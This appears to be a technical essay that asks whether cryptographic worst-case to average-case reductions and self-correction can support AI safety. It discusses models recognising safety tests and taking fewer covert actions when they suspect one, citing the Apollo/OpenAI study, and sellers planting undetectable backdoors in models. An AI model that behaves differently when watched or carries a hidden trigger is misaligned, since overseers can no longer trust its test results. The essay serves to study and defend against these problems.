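The worst-case to average-case reductions for lattices and discrete logarithms rely on five things:

- a precisely defined problem
- a way to turn any instance into random instances from a known distribution
- a designer who can choose that distribution
- a solver that can't tell which instance its input came from
- answers that someone can check and convert into a solution of the original problem

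The lattice argument has three obvious possible counterparts in alignment. In the first, the arbitrary instances are real requests to a deployed AI model, and the model is the solver. In the second, the instances are trained models, and the solver is a safety method such as a deception detector. In the third, a developer hopes that safety tests can stand in for real situations the way random matrices stand in for arbitrary lattices.

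Few problems in alignment are precisely defined. Some requests have exact answers, such as multiplying two numbers, but two careful people can disagree about whether a summary of a contract is misleading. A safety test can have an exact scoring rule, such as whether the model deletes a file the user asked it to keep. But developers want to know whether the model would work against them when it mattered, and nobody has an exact definition of that. Sorting trained models into safe and unsafe ones would require the same definition.

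Randomising the instances is harder still. To hide the number 21 from a discrete-logarithm solver, you can multiply it by a random power of 5. There is no known counterpart for a request such as "pay this supplier $900". Random paraphrases would all still be about paying the same supplier, so a model that misbehaves on those payments would misbehave on every paraphrase.

Randomised smoothing, a defence that queries a model at several points near the input, has the same weakness. It can protect an honestly trained model against small malicious changes to an input. But *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that it doesn't protect against whoever built the model. A malicious developer can corrupt every answer near a chosen input without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy.

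You can randomise a trained network's weights without changing its behaviour, for example by reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections. This doesn't turn an unusual network into a typical one, just as choosing a random basis doesn't change the lattice. Networks can also implement logic circuits, so it is NP-complete to decide whether an arbitrary network with yes-or-no inputs has any input that triggers a given output. Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem therefore almost certainly rules out a non-adaptive reduction from this problem to an average-case problem in NP, unless the reduction uses the solver's internal workings or covers only an easier class of networks.

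Developers have some control over the distributions. They can choose their safety tests as freely as a cryptographer chooses random matrices, but users and attackers choose the real requests. Developers also choose the training data and the random starting weights, but they can't directly choose the distribution of trained models, and nobody can describe that distribution well enough to prove that another procedure samples from it. Training again with new starting weights gives a fresh sample, but it takes about as much computation as the first training run.

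### Models that recognise tests

Ajtai's reduction works because the solver's input doesn't reveal which lattice it came from. A safety test would similarly need to contain no sign that the situation isn't real.

Suppose 30% of real requests contain something that never appears in a test, such as a customer's long account history. A model that behaves perfectly in every test could still misbehave on all of those requests. In general, the rate of any behaviour can differ between tests and deployment by as much as the statistical distance between the two input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The statistical distance between Ajtai's matrices and uniformly random ones is negligible.

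The difference between safety tests and real use is probably large, since current models often recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test and more when they didn't, so they couldn't rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement.

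Tests copied from real requests would narrow the gap for models that only answer questions. The gap is harder to close for agents that act over many steps, because a simulation can be exposed if the agent sends one email and gets no realistic reply.

A deception detector isn't adversarial, but it examines the model it judges, so its errors can depend on which model that is. It can be right about most models and wrong about a rare kind that happens to be dangerous.

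The lattice reductions also depend on checking the solver's answers, which is easy for SIS. In alignment, the difficulty of checking varies. A programmer can test a model's code by running it, but can't quickly check advice whose results will take years to appear. Even when a model clearly passes a safety test, there is no final step, like subtracting the secret exponent, that turns this success into good behaviour in a real situation.

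Individual answers don't always have to be checkable. Regev's proof can use a decision-LWE solver's yes-or-no answers because the reduction can generate random pairs itself and therefore knows their correct label. A comparable test of a deception detector would need models known to be deceptive in the way developers are worried about.

### Self-correction

Simple arithmetic meets all five requirements. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get the right answer on any input from a program that is right on most inputs.

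Suppose a program P is meant to compute f(x) = 7x modulo 101 but is wrong on up to 10% of inputs. You need f(40), and P might be wrong there, perhaps because an attacker knew you would ask.

1. Pick a random number r, say 25.
2. Run P on x + r, which is 65, and on r itself. It returns 51 and 74.
3. Subtract: 51 − 74 is −23, or 78 modulo 101.

This is correct, because 7 × 40 = 280, which is 78 modulo 101. The method works because f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). Taken separately, 65 and 25 are each uniformly random, so P has at most a 10% chance of being wrong on each, and at most a 20% chance of being wrong on at least one. Repeating this with 15 fresh values of r and taking the majority result reduces the chance of an error to about 0.4%, and 51 repetitions reduce it to below one in 100,000. These bounds hold for every x, wherever P's errors are.

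You also need to know that P is right on most inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to test this without a second, trusted program. You pick random x and y and check whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). A program that always returns 0 would pass, so you also check whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 7 for random z. If both equations hold nearly every time, P is almost certainly right on most inputs.

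The same approach works for multiplying integers, as well as matrices and polynomials over finite number systems. To multiply two integers, the corrector splits each one into two random parts and combines the four partial products. Each attempt uses P four times, so if P is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs, the attempt succeeds with probability at least 3/4. *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, a set of MIT course notes, says that self-correction is possible for certain classes of functions. A typical function has no equation connecting its value at one input to its values at random inputs.

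Self-correction can also fail if P remembers earlier queries. Neither 65 nor 25 alone gives any information about 40, but a program that receives both can subtract them. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld avoid this by treating P as a fixed function whose answer to one query can't depend on its other queries. An AI agent with a memory doesn't meet this condition, so you would have to send each query to a separate copy that shares no information with the others.

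### Removing backdoors without finding them

Goldwasser and colleagues extend self-correction to machine learning models that may contain backdoors. In their example, a tax authority buys a fraud-detection model that is 90% accurate. The seller has secretly built the model so that a tiny change to the address on a tax return, such as writing "E 64th St." instead of "East 64th Street", makes it approve a fraudulent return. The seller may be able to use cryptography to make this backdoor impossible to detect. The proposed defence is meant to remove a backdoor without having to detect it, and to do no harm if there is none.

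The cleaned predictions are guaranteed to be practically the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. They match those of a clean model the buyer would have been happy to use, such as one she had trained herself, but they may still be wrong sometimes. The buyer first has to check the suspect model's average accuracy, which takes only a modest number of random examples. She has to assume only that the correct answers nearly follow a certain kind of pattern.

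The simplest pattern is a linear function of n real numbers. The method for 7x modulo 101 doesn't work here, because real inputs have a limited range. If they run from 0 to 10 and you want the prediction at 1, subtracting a random 7 gives −6, where nobody has checked the model. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through the input, each uniformly distributed over the allowed region when taken separately. They extend the line through the model's two predictions to the input, repeat this many times, and take the median of the results.

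Extending the line magnifies errors, especially in high dimensions. In a 100-dimensional ball, a random point is on average 99% of the radius from the centre. If the input is at the centre, the two random points are almost equally far away, so a small error in one prediction tilts the line a lot. For n = 100, the suspect model must be accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs to guarantee an error of at most one unit on every input. An attacker can still choose where the prediction falls within that one-unit margin. A refined version loses less accuracy and prevents attackers from biasing the average prediction, provided any errors in the true labels are random and not malicious.

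The method needs no training data, and the number of queries to the suspect model doesn't grow with n. Training a linear model from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

For polynomials of degree d, the method fits a curve through d + 1 points on a line. Errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants, which is 160,000 for n = 100 and d = 2. Large increases in error are unavoidable if the cleaned prediction has to be close to the true polynomial. For example, in a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the polynomial 1 − ‖x‖² is below 0.1 on 99.5% of the ball but equals 1 at the centre. A model that always outputs 0 is therefore accurate to within 0.1 on at least 99.5% of inputs whether the true polynomial is this one or zero everywhere, so its outputs can't be used to tell which polynomial is the true one.

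The remaining class consists of functions of n yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of "yes" inputs in a chosen group is even or odd. The method requires every non-zero weight to be at least some threshold τ. It queries the suspect model to find the parities with large weights, then re-estimates those weights from trustworthy data. A backdoor that affects few enough combinations of input values can't change which weights are large, so the cleaned model doesn't depend on it.

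Querying the suspect model can make cleaning it less work than retraining it. Cryptographers believe it is hard to find a single hidden parity from random examples with some wrong labels, which is LWE with q = 2, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the parity efficiently when it can choose the inputs.

The theorem requires a very accurate model. A decision tree of depth at most six on 64 variables can have weights as small as 1/32, in which case the suspect model can be wrong on at most one input in about 147,000. Even with the largest possible τ, the limit is one input in 144, so the theorem doesn't cover the tax authority's model, which is wrong on one return in ten.

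All three methods also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, but tax returns are not. If the correct answers have no structure, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader patterns that are common in real data would also work, and whether a defender could do more by inspecting the model's code or weights.

Christiano and three colleagues studied a related game in 2024. Their attacker chooses both the correct function and the backdoor, but the input is random, whereas in Goldwasser and colleagues' version nature determines the correct answers and the attacker chooses the input. Christiano's defender can inspect the model's code, but program obfuscation can leave the defender no better off than someone who learns from examples.

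The backdoor theorems don't depend on how the bad behaviour got into the model. They would also apply to a model that learned it by accident in training, if the model is accurate enough on average and the task fits one of the patterns. Deciding whether an AI agent should carry out an instruction fits no known pattern of this kind.

### Continuous LWE

The lattice theorems also apply directly to machine learning, by showing that some learning problems are hard. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) replaces the whole-number vectors of LWE with random points in ordinary space. The secret is a vector w of length 1. Each sample is a random Gaussian point y and the label γ⟨y, w⟩ modulo 1 with a little noise, where γ is a fixed number. With w = (0.6, 0.8), γ = 3 and y = (0.5, 1), the inner product is 1.1, so the label is 3.3 modulo 1, or 0.3 before noise. The task is to find w, or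 just to distinguish the labels from random numbers.

"Continuous LWE" proves that an efficient solver for the continuous learning with errors problem gives an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates lattice problems on every lattice, to within a fixed power of the dimension n. The theorem requires the parameter γ to be at least 2√n and the noise not to be too small. The proof follows Regev's iterative reduction, but adds Gaussian noise to the lattice samples until their distribution is close to a continuous Gaussian.

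Keeping only the points whose labels are close to 0 leaves a stack of thin parallel layers, which the paper calls "Gaussian pancakes". For n = 100 and γ = 20, the layers are about 1/20 apart in a cloud of width 1. If the lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this stack from an ordinary Gaussian cloud.

This answered the open question of whether an efficient algorithm can at least approximate the overall density of any Gaussian mixture, meaning data drawn from several bell curves. The stack of pancakes is such a mixture, so under the same assumption no efficient algorithm can do this for every mixture, even when the layers barely overlap. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) bases the hardness directly on ordinary LWE. This also gives a classical hardness result and strengthens the result for mixtures.

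The problem is hard only if the layers are close together. A simple algorithm solves it in about e^(γ²) steps, ignoring smaller factors. That is about 55 steps for γ = 2 but about 10¹⁷³ for γ = 20.

In continuous LWE, as in cryptography, a worst-case assumption implies that random instances are hard. This hardness helps whoever wants to hide something, whether that is an encryption user with a secret key or the attacker in the 2022 work on undetectable backdoors. Bruna and colleagues also connect continuous LWE to a classification task from research on models that withstand malicious inputs. Earlier researchers had proved this task hard only for a restricted type of algorithm.

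Such results show that, if the lattice assumptions hold, some models and datasets would defeat every efficient defender. They don't show that ordinary training produces such models, because in the backdoor construction someone deliberately plants the secret.

### Designing the structure in

Perhaps AI developers could build in the structure that a reduction needs. Cryptographers chose uniformly random matrices because Ajtai's theorem covers them, rather than finding a reduction for keys already in use. Developers might choose tasks and system designs for a similar reason. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since an AI system doesn't have to be a single large model that answers free-form requests.

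Some parts of current AI systems nearly have the right structure. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to matrix multiplication, which is self-correctable when the arithmetic is exact. A company that rents computers from a supplier it doesn't trust could, in principle, use self-correction to get the correct matrix products. It would then know that the network had computed exactly what its weights specify, but this wouldn't make a network with harmful weights any less harmful.

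A more promising design requires the model to prove each answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one version, Self-Proving Models, which Amit and colleagues proposed in 2025. A fixed checking program questions the model about each answer before accepting it. The program has to reject false answers from any model, however deceptive. Developers measure how often the program accepts the model's answers, but only on typical inputs.

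For example, if the question is whether 8,051 is prime, the model can answer no and give the factors 83 and 97, which the program multiplies to check the answer. A model that can't find the factors is less useful, but the program will still reject any wrong pair it gives.

This design requires safety in the worst case and usefulness in the typical case. Unlike the lattice reductions, it doesn't have to randomise the question or hide its origin, so it suits AI models that recognise tests. It still needs a question with a checkable answer and a checking program written by hand, and nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether, for example, a business plan is harmless.

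*A perspective on AI safety* expresses the hope that researchers can gradually replace their assumptions about large models with more basic and better-justified ones. Ajtai's theorem did this for SIS by replacing an assumption about random matrices with one about every lattice. Replacing the assumption that a certain pattern of internal activity accompanies every deceptive answer would similarly require a more basic fact about trained networks that implies it, and the note doesn't propose one.

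Building in structure also has drawbacks. Ring lattices made keys short enough for everyday use, but their symmetry gave attackers more to exploit. In AI, the first drawback would probably be reduced ability. A model that computed only low-degree polynomials of its inputs would be easy to correct, but it couldn't hold a conversation.
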